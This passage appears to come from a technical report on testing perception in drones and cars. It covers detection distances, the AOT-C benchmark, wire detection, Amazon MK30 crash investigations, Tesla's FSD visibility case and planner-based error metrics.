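A drone that searches the ground for people must also avoid collisions. It has to know where other aircraft, buildings, cranes, trees and wires are, and how high it is above the ground. Some of this information can come from sources other than its sensors, since many crewed aircraft broadcast their positions by radio and maps show most tall buildings and masts. The sensors have to detect whatever the broadcasts and maps leave out, such as a light aircraft without a transmitter or a crane that went up an hour ago.

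### How far away detection has to happen

The required detection distance *D* depends on how fast the drone and the hazard approach each other and how long an escape takes:

$$D = v_c\,(t_r + t_m)$$

Here $v_c$ is the closing speed, $t_r$ is the time the software needs to confirm a detection and choose an escape, and $t_m$ is the time the manoeuvre needs to open a safe gap. Amazon's MK30 delivery drone cruises at up to 73 mph, or 33 m/s, according to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*. The other values in this table are assumptions:

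| Hazard straight ahead | Closing speed | Reaction | Manoeuvre | Detection distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crane boom | 33 m/s | 2 s | 4 s, to move 24 m sideways | 198 m |
| Drone at the same speed | 66 m/s | 2 s | 4 s, to move 24 m sideways | 396 m |
| Light aircraft at 60 m/s | 93 m/s | 2 s | 6 s, to descend 30 m | 744 m |

Flying the drone at half speed would cut the distance for the crane to 99 metres, but the distance for the aircraft only to 612 metres, because most of the closing speed comes from the aircraft's own motion.

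With the 4,000-pixel camera from the previous section, a light aircraft with an 11-metre wingspan is about 35 pixels wide at 744 metres, and its fuselage is about 5 pixels tall. If both aircraft fly straight at constant speed towards a collision, the light aircraft stays at the same point in the image and only gets bigger. Software that looks for movement against the background therefore has little movement to detect in the most dangerous case.

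A useful test measures the share of encounters in which the drone detects the hazard early enough to avoid it and keeps tracking it. It also counts false alarms per flight hour, since each one can trigger an unnecessary manoeuvre.

### Airborne Object Tracking and AOT-C

Small drones can carry few sensors, so much of the research on detecting other aircraft uses ordinary cameras. In 2021, Amazon's drone delivery service, Prime Air, hosted a competition that introduced the Airborne Object Tracking (AOT) dataset. The dataset contains about 5,000 flight sequences, averaging two minutes each, with more than 3.3 million labelled frames. In *Common Corruptions for Evaluating and Enhancing Robustness in Air-to-Air Visual Object Detection* (2024), Arsenos, Karampinis and colleagues call it the largest dataset of its kind that they know of.

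They made a corrupted version of its test images, AOT-C, with the same method as the road benchmarks. It has seven corruptions at four severities: fog, rain, low light, ISO noise (the grain that appears when a camera amplifies a weak signal), colour quantization (fewer shades of each colour), and a lens focused too near or too far. Eight detectors trained on clean AOT images then looked for planes, helicopters and drones, which the scoring treats as a single class. These are their mean APs in percent at an IoU of 0.5:

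| | Mean AP | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 58.5 | – |
| Fog | 54.8 | 3.7 |
| Rain | 53.9 | 4.5 |
| Focused too far | 44.4 | 14.1 |
| Colour quantization | 34.2 | 24.3 |
| Focused too near | 31.0 | 27.5 |
| Low light | 29.1 | 29.4 |
| ISO noise | 13.8 | 44.6 |

Arsenos and colleagues conclude that bad weather has little effect on the detectors. That holds for their fog and rain, but they also class low light as weather, and it did more harm than anything except ISO noise. The fog result is partly due to the benchmark's design, which was meant to keep objects visible at every severity. YOLOv5 scored slightly higher in fog than on clean images (66.0 against 64.6). Real fog can hide an aircraft completely. By the formula used for simulated fog on roads, 64% of the light from an aircraft 744 metres away gets through when visibility is 5 km, but only 11% when it is 1 km. AOT-C's severities,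 like KITTI-C's, aren't tied to visibility distances.

The researchers also flew two drones with different cameras in bright light, cloud and light rain, and collected 10,641 images. They tested every detector on these images twice, before and after further training on corrupted AOT images:

| | Clean AOT | AOT-C | Real flights | Real flights, after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 64.6 | 52.1 | 37.3 | 48.6 |
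| YOLOX | 69.3 | 45.7 | 32.7 | 37.9 |
| YOLOv8 | 56.4 | 41.3 | 24.8 | 30.4 |
| DiffusionDet | 63.8 | 39.6 | 28.5 | 29.3 |
| CenterNet2 | 66.2 | 36.9 | 38.9 | 42.3 |
| Faster R-CNN | 52.9 | 32.4 | 29.0 | 32.9 |
| DETR | 58.7 | 29.1 | 33.4 | 39.1 |
| RetinaNet | 35.7 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 16.7 |

The AOT-C column is the plain average of the published scores for the seven corruptions. The paper's own averages differ. For YOLOv5, they are 53.5 in the tables and 51.4 in the text.

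After further training, all eight detectors improved on the real flights, by 4.8 points on average, while their scores on clean AOT images fell by about 1 point. This is stronger evidence than a gain on simulated corruptions, because the test images came from other cameras and places. However, some of the gain may come from the extra training rather than the corruptions. The sample is also limited, because 10,641 images at 5 frames per second amount to only about 35 minutes of video.

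The results give less support to the paper's claim that detectors that are robust to corruptions also perform well on real flights. The rank correlation with real-flight scores before further training is only about 0.3 for the AOT-C scores (0.4 with the published averages), compared with about 0.7 for the clean AOT scores. Eight detectors are too few to draw a firm conclusion, but the clean score would have been a better guide for choosing among them for these flights. Arsenos and colleagues also attribute the YOLO detectors' robustness to their one-stage design, which finds and classifies objects in a single step, but RetinaNet, which came last, has a one-stage design too.

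None of these scores shows whether a detector finds aircraft at the distances in the first table.

### Wires and other thin obstacles

In the same camera, a cable 1 centimetre thick appears 2.4 pixels wide at 10 metres and 1 pixel wide at 24 metres. At 198 metres, it covers about an eighth of a pixel's width and barely changes the pixel's brightness. A drone cruising at 33 m/s therefore can't rely on seeing such a cable in time. It has to fly above the cables, use a map, or look for the poles that hold them up.

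Public data on wires are scarce, so in 2017 Ratnesh Madaan and colleagues trained networks on real photographs with computer-drawn wires. TTPLA, a dataset that Rabab Abdelfattah and colleagues released in 2020, has 1,100 aerial images with 8,987 outlined power lines and transmission towers. It is better suited to inspecting power lines than to testing whether a rising drone would detect a thin cable above a garden.

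Pixel overlap, measured as intersection over union (IoU), is a poor score for wires because a harmless error can reduce it to zero. If a wire is 2 pixels wide and the software draws it 1 pixel too high, the IoU is 0.33. If the software draws it 2 pixels too high, the IoU is zero, although that error is less than a centimetre at a distance of 10 metres. The same 2-pixel error on a crane boom 40 pixels wide gives an IoU of 0.90. The share of correctly classified pixels is too lenient. A wire 2 pixels wide that crosses a 4,000 × 3,000 image covers 0.07% of it, so software that never reports a wire still classifies 99.93% of the pixels correctly.

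Bounding boxes don't help with wires either, because a wire along one diagonal of the image has the same box as a wire along the other, and that box fills the whole image.

Allowing a tolerance works better. Recall is then the share of the labelled wire's length that has a predicted wire pixel within, say, 3 pixels, and precision is the share of predicted wire pixels within the same distance of a labelled wire. The tester should also count how many individual wires the software detects, because software that traces 95% of the total length can still miss the one wire in the drone's path.

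Even a perfect outline of a wire doesn't give its distance. Two cameras mounted side by side measure distance from how far an object shifts between their images. A horizontal wire looks the same after a sideways shift, so that shift is hard to measure. The tester therefore needs to hang wires at several angles and check the estimated distance as well as the outline.

### What happened to Amazon's drones

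The MK30's accidents allow only a limited comparison with these tests, because Amazon hasn't published its detection scores and investigators have named a cause in only some cases.

On 16 December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 drones crashed at the company's test range in Pendleton, Oregon. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US aviation accidents, found that a recent software update caused an incorrect altitude reading, which led to a loss of engine power in flight. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the NTSB record, WPR25LA063.

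*Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a Bloomberg report carried by Claims Journal, reports, citing NTSB documents, that false lidar readings led the software to register a landing and shut down the propellers. The first drone was 217 feet (66 metres) up and the second 183 feet. The altitude error is established, but the role of rain is disputed. According to Bloomberg, the update had made the lidar more easily confused by rain, and the drones were flying in light rain. FLYING, however, reports that the NTSB's final report recorded no rain in the area that day.

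The MK30's predecessor also had two switches on its underside that closed when they touched the ground. One of Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that two of the older drone's three sensors had to agree before the software confirmed a landing. Under that rule, a false lidar reading alone could not have confirmed a landing. Amazon called the reporting misleading and rejected the assumption that the old system would have prevented the crashes. It said it had found ways to replicate the switches and now used several sensor inputs. In a statement reprinted by Drone News Africa, the company also said it expected such incidents at a closed site where it pushes aircraft past their limits.

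Testing object detection would not have exposed this fault, because the error was in the drone's estimate of its own height. Developers can look for such faults by running every new software version on recorded flights over wet, dusty and reflective ground, and then feeding it false heights during a simulated landing. The drone should pass only if no single sensor can stop the propellers in the air. A check for implausible changes in height may also catch some errors. For example, a drop from 66 metres to zero in a tenth of a second would mean that the drone was falling at 660 m/s.

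Two months later, a planned test at Pendleton produced a different failure. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* describes how Amazon's staff put a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above a hovering MK30. The MK30 detected the other drone, descended to avoid it and struck the cart. The MK30 then came to rest, made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The NTSB gave the probable cause as the drone's failure to maintain clearance from an obstacle, but did not establish whether the software missed the cart or detected it and descended anyway. A benchmark like AOT-C would have counted the first part of this flight as a success. Tests of avoidance should therefore include encounters in which the obvious escape route is blocked.

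### The crane in Arizona

On 1 October 2025, two MK30s on delivery flights hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. The NTSB's factual accounts, WPR26LA001 and WPR26LA002, appear in NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N579PA* (2025) and NTSB Reports' *October 1, 2025 · Amazon Com Services MK30 · N791PA* (2025). They give this sequence:

| Time | Event |
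|---|---|
| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30–08:00 | Workers erect the crane |
| 09:49 | The first drone hits it |
| 09:56 | The second drone leaves the delivery centre |
| 09:58 | The second drone hits the crane |

The planned route was about 200 feet (61 metres) above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet. The first drone was still at about 200 feet when its data ended, 150 feet west of the crane, a distance it would have covered in 1.4 seconds at top cruising speed. The second drone's last data show it dropping from 200 feet to 60 in four seconds and ending east of the crane. It had been flying east, so the drop is consistent with a fall after the impact, but FLYING notes that the order of events is unclear.

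Neither account gives a cause. Niles's *Amazon on the Lookout for Moving Obstacles After Delivery Drones Hit Crane* reports that Amazon told CNN its internal review had found no issue with the drones or their supporting technology, and that it had added visual inspections for moving obstructions. The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association argued that two crashes into one obstacle pointed to a systemic problem. The public record doesn't show whether the drones' sensors detected the crane, or whether the software was meant to react to such an obstacle in cruise flight. An appendix to the FAA's *Estimated Noise Levels for Amazon Prime Air MK30 Drone* (2025) describes the drone as having "detect and avoid" technology but gives no detection distance.

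Visibility was 10 miles, in daylight and calm air, so adding fog or noise to test images would not have reproduced these conditions. The more relevant test is to raise a crane boom or lattice mast across a route after the map is finished and fly the drone towards it at cruising speed. The tester then varies the boom's angle and the background, and records how far away the drone is when it first detects the obstacle stably and when it first changes course. If the drone isn't designed to avoid cranes in flight, the test should instead cover the ground crew's procedure for finding them. Amazon's crews scanned the area in the morning and again around midday, so a new crane could have gone unnoticed for hours.

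The drone in the second strike left about seven minutes after the first drone had stopped recording, so another test is needed. An operator can simulate the sudden loss of a drone and check whether the system holds back the next flight on the same route.

### Two cables

On 18 November 2025, an Amazon MK30 delivery drone in Waco, Texas, clipped what Amazon called a "thin, overhead internet cable" after a delivery, according to FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable*. The drone then made what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, which is an automatic landing for unexpected situations. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) opened an investigation, but the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) did not.

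A similar strike on 20 November 2026 ended worse. An MK30 had just made a delivery to a house in Huntington Woods, near Detroit. According to the FAA's preliminary report, quoted by Mint, it struck a fibre cable and a garage and became entangled in power lines during take-off. The customer said he saw the drone rise into the wire and lose control. Amazon said the drone "landed on a resident's garage" and that nobody was hurt. The FAA is investigating. The NTSB had not decided whether to investigate as of the latest account, WOWO's *NTSB gathering information after Amazon delivery drone crashes onto Michigan garage*. Michael Healander, whose company coordinates drone traffic, gave WXYZ an outside opinion that maps miss some low-altitude hazards, and he suggested more detection on the aircraft.

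Both strikes happened as the drone climbed away, when cables are hard to detect. The MK30 drops its package from about 4 metres up and then climbs vertically. If it climbs at 3 m/s, needs 2 seconds to react and brakes at 2 m/s², it travels about 8 metres before it stops. A cable 7 metres above the ground is 3 metres above the hovering drone, so the drone has to detect the cable during the descent and store its position, or check the space above before it climbs.

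Testers can check whether a delivery drone avoids cables by flying it at a closed site with cables of several thicknesses, heights and angles, against bright sky and dark trees. The drone makes the whole delivery, and the testers record the smallest gap between propeller and cable. Such flights can expose a common weakness but can't establish a very low failure rate. Amazon reports nearly 6,000 deliveries a day. At that volume, one failure per million deliveries would mean a failure about every five and a half months. Testers would need about 3 million deliveries without a failure to show by testing alone that failures are no more frequent than that.

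### What the standards ask for

ASTM F3442 is a standard for drones that have to avoid crewed aircraft. ASTM, a standards organization, published it in 2020 and revised it in 2023. It doesn't require a particular sensor or AP. Its central measure is the risk ratio:

$$\text{risk ratio} = \frac{P(\text{near mid-air collision with the system})}{P(\text{near mid-air collision without it})}$$

A near mid-air collision means coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The 2020 edition allows a risk ratio of up to 0.30 for aircraft that don't broadcast their position and 0.18 for those that do. So if 500 of 10,000 simulated encounters with aircraft that don't broadcast end in a near mid-air collision without the system, at most 150 may with it.

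The standard also limits how often the drone may come within 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically of an aircraft. Avoiding this wider zone requires detecting aircraft much earlier. In the head-on example, the drone needs 17 seconds to react and descend 250 feet at 5 m/s. To finish descending before the aircraft is 2,000 feet away, it has to detect the aircraft at about 2.2 km, where the wingspan is 12 pixels wide and the fuselage less than 2 pixels tall. A drone flying at 200 feet can't descend 250 feet, so it would have to turn away or climb.

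Such a simulation requires the probability of detection at each distance, measured in flight against aircraft of different sizes, and the errors in estimated position and speed. AOT-C can't supply these figures. F3442's risk ratios cover only crewed aircraft, so a drone could meet them and still fail to avoid obstacles such as cranes.

In the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asks developers to define the operating conditions of the learned component, show that the data cover them, and keep the test data independent of the training data. EASA also asks for evidence that the component is stable, meaning that small changes in the input don't cause large changes in the output, and that it is robust in adverse conditions. Developers must check the software again in the form that runs on the aircraft, because shrinking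 a network to fit a small computer can change its results.

Corruption tests can supply part of this evidence if the developer matches the severity of the corruptions to the stated operating conditions. The 2024 paper is non-binding guidance and covers systems that assist people or work with them, leaving more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal specifications, NPA 2025-07. A developer whose drone avoids obstacles without waiting for a pilot should agree early with the regulator on acceptable evidence, including the distance at which the drone must detect a cable.

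## Testing whether a system notices that it cannot see

When fog hides a pedestrian from the camera, a detector can output the same empty list of objects that it outputs on an empty road, and the planning software then gets no signal to slow down. This is a silent failure, meaning the system does not report it. Search drones have the same problem, as AegisBench showed when images full of people produced empty results.

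### The same detector with and without a warning

Suppose cars A and B use the same detector, which can find a pedestrian in thick fog only within 20 metres. Both drive through the fog at 30 mph on wet asphalt, where stopping takes 51 metres. Car A keeps its speed. Car B runs a monitor, a program that estimates whether the sensor data are still good enough to drive on. The monitor's warning makes the car slow to 15 mph, a speed from which it can stop in 16 metres. After such a warning, other cars might hand control to the driver or pull over, and a drone might climb and fly home.

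Cars A and B get the same mAP because their detectors draw the same boxes on the same frames, and mAP doesn't count the monitor's output. If car B's software also discarded doubtful boxes in fog, its recall would fall and its mAP would probably be lower than car A's. Tests with unfamiliar objects also don't show whether software notices that it can't see, because they measure whether it flags something visible.

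### Missed degradations, false alarms and warning time

Before counting a monitor's mistakes, the tester has to define when the monitor should warn. It is better to base this definition on the detector's own results than on weather alone, because one detector may work in fog that makes another useless. For example, the tester can call a system degraded when, at its frozen threshold, it no longer reliably finds a standard target at the distance the car needs to stop.

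A missed degradation is then a degraded stretch of road with no warning, and a false alarm is a warning while the detector still works well enough. Reducing one usually increases the other. Here is an invented monitor at three settings, over 10,000 hours of driving with 100 degraded stretches:

| Setting | Missed degradations | False alarms | Share of warnings that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
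| Sensitive | 5 | 2,000 | 5% |
| Medium | 20 | 500 | 14% |
| Strict | 50 | 50 | 50% |

At the medium setting, six out of seven warnings are wrong because degraded stretches are so rare, even though there is only one false alarm per 20 hours. Drivers may learn to ignore the warnings. The tester should freeze the setting before the test, as with the detector's threshold. Otherwise, a developer could report the 5 misses from one setting and the 50 false alarms from another.

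A correct warning can also come too late. If the car is *d* metres from a hazard when the warning starts, the driver has

$$t = \frac{d-b}{v}$$

seconds before braking must begin, where *b* is the braking distance and *v* the speed in metres per second. At 80 km/h (22 m/s) on dry asphalt, *b* is 34 metres by the formula that Vassilev and colleagues use. Assume that a driver needs 4 seconds to look up, understand the situation and brake. The warning then has to start at least 123 metres before the hazard.

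In fog that limits visibility to 50 metres, no ordinary camera will detect a stopped car from 123 metres away. The monitor therefore has to warn about the fog before any hazard comes into view. A monitor that reacts only when the tracker loses the car ahead will often react too late, and it won't react at all if the tracker never detected that car.

### What confidence can and cannot reveal

The simplest monitor would warn whenever the detector's confidence drops. This works only if confidence reflects how often the detector is right. A detector is calibrated if, for example, about 80 of every 100 boxes with 80% confidence are correct. This invented detector is perfectly calibrated in clear weather but not in fog:

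| Confidence | Boxes in clear weather | Correct | Boxes in fog | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 500 | 90% | 200 | 75% |
| 80% | 300 | 80% | 200 | 55% |
| 60% | 200 | 60% | 100 | 35% |

The average confidence barely changes, from 81% in clear weather to 80% in fog, while the share of correct boxes falls from 81% to 59%. A monitor that tracked average confidence would miss almost all of this drop.

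A common summary is the expected calibration error,

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{n}\,|a_b - c_b|,$$

where $n_b$ is the number of boxes in confidence group *b*, *n* is the total, $a_b$ is the share of correct boxes in the group and $c_b$ is its average confidence. The ECE is zero in clear weather and 0.21 in fog. Testers therefore need to measure calibration separately in each condition. They also need enough boxes in each confidence group. The required IoU matters too, because a stricter limit turns some correct boxes into errors without changing their confidence.

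A detector can be perfectly calibrated and still miss most of the objects it should detect. Suppose the foggy images contain 1,000 pedestrians and the detector outputs 100 boxes, all with 80% confidence, of which 80 are correct. The expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, but recall is 8%. The other 920 pedestrians don't affect the ECE because they have no boxes, and so no confidence scores to compare with the truth.

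The software can estimate, for every patch of road, the probability that it is free. Testers then have a number to check even for the patch under a pedestrian the software missed. If the estimates are accurate, about one in 100 of the patches given a 99% chance of being free will turn out to be occupied. Most patches are empty and easy to classify, so testers should score the patches in the car's path separately.

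### Models that answer without looking

Vision-language models could, in principle, report a blocked camera in words. *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?* (Xie, Kong and colleagues, ICCV 2025) tests how such models respond when images are poor or missing. Its benchmark, DriveBench, has 19,200 frames and 20,498 question-answer pairs about perception, prediction, planning and the explanation of driving decisions. It covers 17 settings: clean images, 15 corruptions (including darkness, fog and a crashed camera), and text alone.

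The 12 models often gave plausible answers based on general knowledge or cues in the question rather than on the image. This was most common when the image was degraded or missing. This kind of silent failure is particularly awkward because a fluent answer about the traffic ahead looks like evidence that the camera is working.

The usual scores can hide a model's failure to use its images. *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts* (2025) reports that in DriveLM-nuScenes, a set of questions about nuScenes scenes, "Going Straight" is the correct answer to about 78.6% of the multiple-choice questions about the car's behaviour. A model that always picks this answer would score about 78.6% without an image, and its relative drop in fog would be close to zero, which a tester could mistake for robustness. A score of 80% with images is therefore hardly evidence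 that a model uses them.

Running the same questions without images shows whether a model relies on the images to answer. Suppose model C scores 80% on clean images, 79% on dark ones and 78% on text alone, while model D scores 76%, 60% and 35%. Model C scores higher in every setting, but only D clearly uses the images. Testers can also balance the questions so that each answer is correct equally often, or swap in an image from another scene and check whether the model's answer changes. The answer list needs a "cannot tell" option, because otherwise the model has no correct way to respond to a black image.

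Open-ended answers are harder to score. DriveBench's developers used a GPT model to grade them. According to *Robust Driving QA through Metadata-Grounded Context and Task-Specific Prompts*, they warn that these grades can be distorted if the grader lacks clear context or criteria. A grader given only text may score a detailed description of a car highly even if the car isn't there.

Xie and colleagues also found that models showed some awareness of a corruption when the question mentioned it, and they suggest using this to make the models more reliable. Driving software therefore has to ask about image quality regularly, since a model may not mention a problem unprompted. But a question such as "What can you see in this foggy scene?" already tells the model about the fog. A fair test uses the same neutral question about image quality for clean and corrupted images, and counts false alarms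 on the clean ones. All 12 models came out before 2025, so current models may do better. Anyone who plans to use one should repeat the text-only test on it first.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

The most prominent real-world case involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies only on cameras and requires the driver to supervise it constantly. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US vehicle safety regulator, opened an investigation into FSD in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal.

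The focus of the case has since narrowed. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE24031-01* (2024) described the alleged defect as a failure to detect or respond properly to reduced visibility. By March 2026, the alleged defect was that FSD's "degradation detection system" failed to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately.

According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), Tesla introduced this monitor when it began dropping radar from its cars in mid-2021. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, the monitor missed common conditions that impaired the cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. In Tesla's responses, NHTSA found more crashes in which FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

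On 18 March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes. The agency is also examining six more recent incidents. These figures can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because not every equipped car uses FSD and the vehicle count doesn't show how far the cars were driven. Nor can they be used to calculate how often the monitor fails, because investigators selected drives that ended in a crash and did not count those in which a warning worked. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting.

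Tesla began work on an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the fatal crash. Tesla's analysis indicated that the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, but not that it would have prevented them. NHTSA does not report a possible effect on the other six. In March, NHTSA still had no information on when the update went out or which cars had it.

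According to NHTSA, Tesla also said in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes in its cameras. Reading the sensor more directly may preserve detail that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't recover light that fog or dust has blocked. NHTSA has asked for test results and for a list of the cars that have the feature.

The public can check little of this. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2024), Tesla asked NHTSA to keep its marked answers permanently secret, arguing that they would help competitors and could be used to smear its brand. A later answer has no public version, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025). Transport Topics reported that Tesla didn't immediately respond to Bloomberg's request for comment when NHTSA upgraded the case.

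One argument in Tesla's favour is that the driver is responsible for watching the road. Topka (2025), who directs NHTSA's defect investigations, noted in an email that Tesla's manuals tell drivers to keep their hands on the wheel and stay attentive at all times. An attentive driver will often notice fog without an alert, but she may not know how much fog the cameras can handle, and Tesla's public messages make this harder to judge. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter from July, NHTSA asks Tesla whether several of these messages are accurate, including a post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

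The letter set a deadline of 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended this to 23 September for eight answers, including those on the crashes, the driver alerts and false braking. *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (Digital Trends, October 2026) lists no recall or closure in the visibility case after its upgrade in March.

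### A test with glare, fog and dust

NHTSA's July letter is a useful starting point for a test, because it asks for most of the right quantities. They include how far away FSD can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. The letter also asks for the monitor's thresholds, its counts of correct and wrong decisions, and the time between each step from the first sign of poor visibility to the moment the system disengages. A tester could turn these requests into the following procedure:

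1. **Measure the driver first.** In a driving simulator, drivers supervise the system until its real alert appears at a moment they can't predict. The tester records how long they take to brake, and uses the time within which 95% of them do so. The design of the alert matters. According to NHTSA, a 2024 update changed Tesla's "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime.
2. **Set up a known hazard.** On a closed road, a soft dummy car stands at a surveyed position. A trained safety driver can override the system. The tester repeats some runs without the dummy, to check that the monitor reacts to the conditions and not just to losing an object.
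3. **Raise one condition in steps.** For fog, the tester lowers visibility from 400 metres to 200, 100, 70 and 50. For glare, a lamp near the camera's line of sight gets brighter in steps, with a light meter next to the lens. For dust, a fan blows a set amount of powder across the road.
4. **Record five times in every run.** These are when the condition begins, when the monitor detects it, when the alert starts, when the system disengages or brakes, and when the car would have to start braking to avoid the dummy.
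5. **Repeat the steps in reverse and at different speeds of onset.** A monitor that looks for sudden changes may catch a dust cloud but miss fog that thickens over ten minutes.

A tester can put dust on the same scale as fog by measuring how much light passes through it. When a fraction *T* of the light gets through *L* metres of dust, the formula for simulated fog gives a visibility of about $-3L/\ln T$. If 60% gets through 10 metres, for example, visibility is about 59 metres. The dust and fog steps are then comparable, though dust and fog of equal density can still affect a detector differently.

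Here are invented results for fog at 80 km/h on a dry road. The car needs 56 metres to stop on its own, including one second to react, and the driver needs 4 seconds:

| Visibility | Dummy detected from | Alert starts at | Time left for the driver | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 m | 180 m | No alert | – | Correct |
| 200 m | 110 m | No alert | – | Correct |
| 100 m | 60 m | 300 m | 12.0 s | False alarm |
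| 70 m | 40 m | 90 m | 2.5 s | Alert too late |
| 50 m | 25 m | No alert | – | Silent failure |

The alert at 100 metres counts as a false alarm because the car could still have stopped, though with only 4 metres to spare. The tester should list such borderline cases separately, since penalizing them encourages developers to delay the alert. A test that checked only whether an alert appeared would have passed the car at 70 metres.

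Testers should also repeat the glare runs with the driver wearing sunglasses, to check the system that monitors her attention. Digital Trends reports that, according to Tesla's owner's manual, camera-based driver monitoring doesn't activate when sunglasses hide the driver's eyes. Many drivers put on sunglasses when the sun is low, so the same glare could impair the road cameras and lead the driver to put on sunglasses that keep the monitoring from activating.

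By the rule of three, developers can't do enough runs on a closed road to establish a low miss rate. They can get more cases by running the monitor on recordings of real fog, dust and low sun, which lets them time its warnings without putting anyone at risk. They should include long drives in good visibility to count false alarms, and repeat the whole set after every software update that changes the cameras' image processing, the detector or the monitor's threshold.

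## Measuring how perception errors change driving

The same loss of detection range can be harmless at one speed and cause a crash at another. Suppose a car's software takes 0.5 seconds to react to an obstacle, and the brakes then slow the car at a steady 6 m/s². From a speed of *v* metres per second, the car needs

$$d = 0.5\,v + \frac{v^2}{2 \times 6}$$

metres to stop. That is about 31 metres from 60 km/h and 78 metres from 100 km/h. In clear air, the detector finds a stopped lorry from 80 metres away, but in fog from only 45. At 60 km/h, the car stops in time in both cases. At 100 km/h, it stops 2 metres short of the lorry in clear air, but in fog it hits the lorry at about 72 km/h. A range of 45 metres is enough only up to about 73 km/h.

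Two detectors can also have equal scores but lead to different outcomes. In a test set with lorries spread evenly from 0 to 100 metres away, detector A might find 45% of them at every distance, while detector B finds all of those within 45 metres and none beyond. If neither raises false alarms, both have a recall of 45% and an AP of 0.45. In a car that travels at 100 km/h and records 20 frames a second, A has about 15 chances to find a stopped lorry between 100 and 78 metres. If its misses are independent, A misses all 15 times in about one approach in 8,000, whereas B never finds the lorry in time.

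In a less extreme case, *A Step Towards Efficient Evaluation of Complex Perception Tasks in Simulation* (2021) replaced a detector with simpler statistical models of its behaviour. The models seemed to fit the training data about equally well, but a planner's performance differed measurably depending on which model it used.

One remedy is to weight each error by its consequences. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) proposes scoring errors by the effort a car would need to avoid a collision. In the fog example, the car would have to brake at 3.8 m/s² from 60 km/h, which is easy, but at 12.4 m/s² from 100 km/h, which ordinary tyres can't deliver.

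### Comparing plans made from true and detected objects

Another approach is to run the same planner on the true objects and on the detected ones, then compare the plans. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020), in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics*, introduced a score of this kind called planning KL-divergence (PKL). It works as follows:

1. Train a planner on recorded drives. From a map and the objects of the past 2 seconds, it predicts where the car will be at 16 moments over the next 4 seconds. Each prediction is a grid of 30-centimetre squares with a probability for each square.
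2. Run the planner on the labelled objects, $o^*$.
3. Run it again on the objects that detector *A* finds in the sensor data *s*.
4. Measure how far the second set of probabilities departs from the first, and add up the results.

$$\text{PKL}(A) = \sum_{\Delta} D_{KL}\Big(p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid o^*)\,\Big\|\,p(x_{t+\Delta} \mid A(s))\Big), \qquad D_{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

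As a simplified example, suppose the planner has two options at a crossing and, given the true objects, assigns 90% to stopping and 10% to driving on. If the detector misses a pedestrian, these probabilities might change to 20% and 80%, for a divergence of 1.15. If it misses a parked car behind a fence, they might change to 88% and 12%, for a divergence of 0.002, yet AP penalizes both misses equally.

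The error with the worst PKL score on nuScenes was a false alarm right in front of the car, which made a lorry ahead appear to be reversing. Philion and colleagues also picked 75 scenes in which PKL and NDS ranked the danger of two sets of errors in opposite order. People recruited online agreed with PKL's ranking in 79% of 730 responses. This is evidence that PKL matches human intuition, but the errors were artificial, and some comments suggested that participants had misunderstood the task.

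The main weakness is that the score depends on one planner, so it can't reflect anything important that the planner leaves out. For example, Philion and colleagues' grid ends 60 metres ahead of the car. That suits slow city traffic, but their score can't penalize a detector for missing a lorry at 70 metres, a distance at which a car travelling at 100 km/h should already be braking.

A changed plan also isn't the same as harm. A false obstacle on an empty road may cause a wide but safe detour, while a small change of course may end in a collision. Li and Yang (2023), in *Transcendental Idealism of Planner*, therefore use the planner's own ratings of its options. Let $EU_p(a)$ be the expected value of action *a* given the true objects, $EU_q(a)$ its value given the detected ones, and $a^*$ the best action given the true objects. Their score is

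$$\text{TIP} = \min_a \Big\{\big[EU_q(a^*) - EU_q(a)\big] - \big[EU_p(a^*) - EU_p(a)\big]\Big\}.$$

In one example, a traffic cone stands safely at the edge of the road. Driving on has a value of 0 and braking hard a value of −5, so driving on is better by 5. The detector then wrongly places the cone in the car's path, which lowers the value of driving on to −10. Braking is now better by 5, so the score is −10.

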